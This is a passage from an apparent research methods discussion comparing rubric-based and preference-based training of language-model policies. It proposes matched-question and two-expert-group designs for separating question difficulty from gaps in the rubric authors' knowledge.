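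| Cause of the original pattern | Rubric and preference scores on the 80 matched questions | Scores on questions beyond the authors | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' knowledge | 60 and 55 | 48 and 54 | −11 |
| Difficulty | 49 and 54 | 48 and 54 | −1 |

With only 80 matched questions, the standard error rises to about 4, which is still small enough to tell these two cases apart. To avoid the selection trap, the researchers should choose the matched questions using one batch of the untrained policy's answers and confirm their difficulty using another batch.

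Matching can't remove every difference. Of two questions on which the policy scores 50, one may be hard because it needs a long calculation and the other because it depends on a rare fact. A stronger design uses two groups of authors with different knowledge, such as emergency physicians and kidney specialists. Each group would write rubrics and make choices for the same prompts, and the researchers would train a rubric policy and a preference policy for each group. The test would include questions that only the emergency physicians can answer and others that only the kidney specialists can.

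Two groups of experts can write separate rubrics, with every test question within one group's knowledge and beyond the other's. If rubric training does relatively badly on some questions because they are difficult, it will do so whichever group wrote the rubrics. If the cause is a gap in the authors' knowledge, the questions it does badly on will change with the group. Using two groups doubles the number of rubric and preference runs and the expert time, so it makes sense to try the test first with two language models as the authors, each trained on a different half of a set of invented facts.
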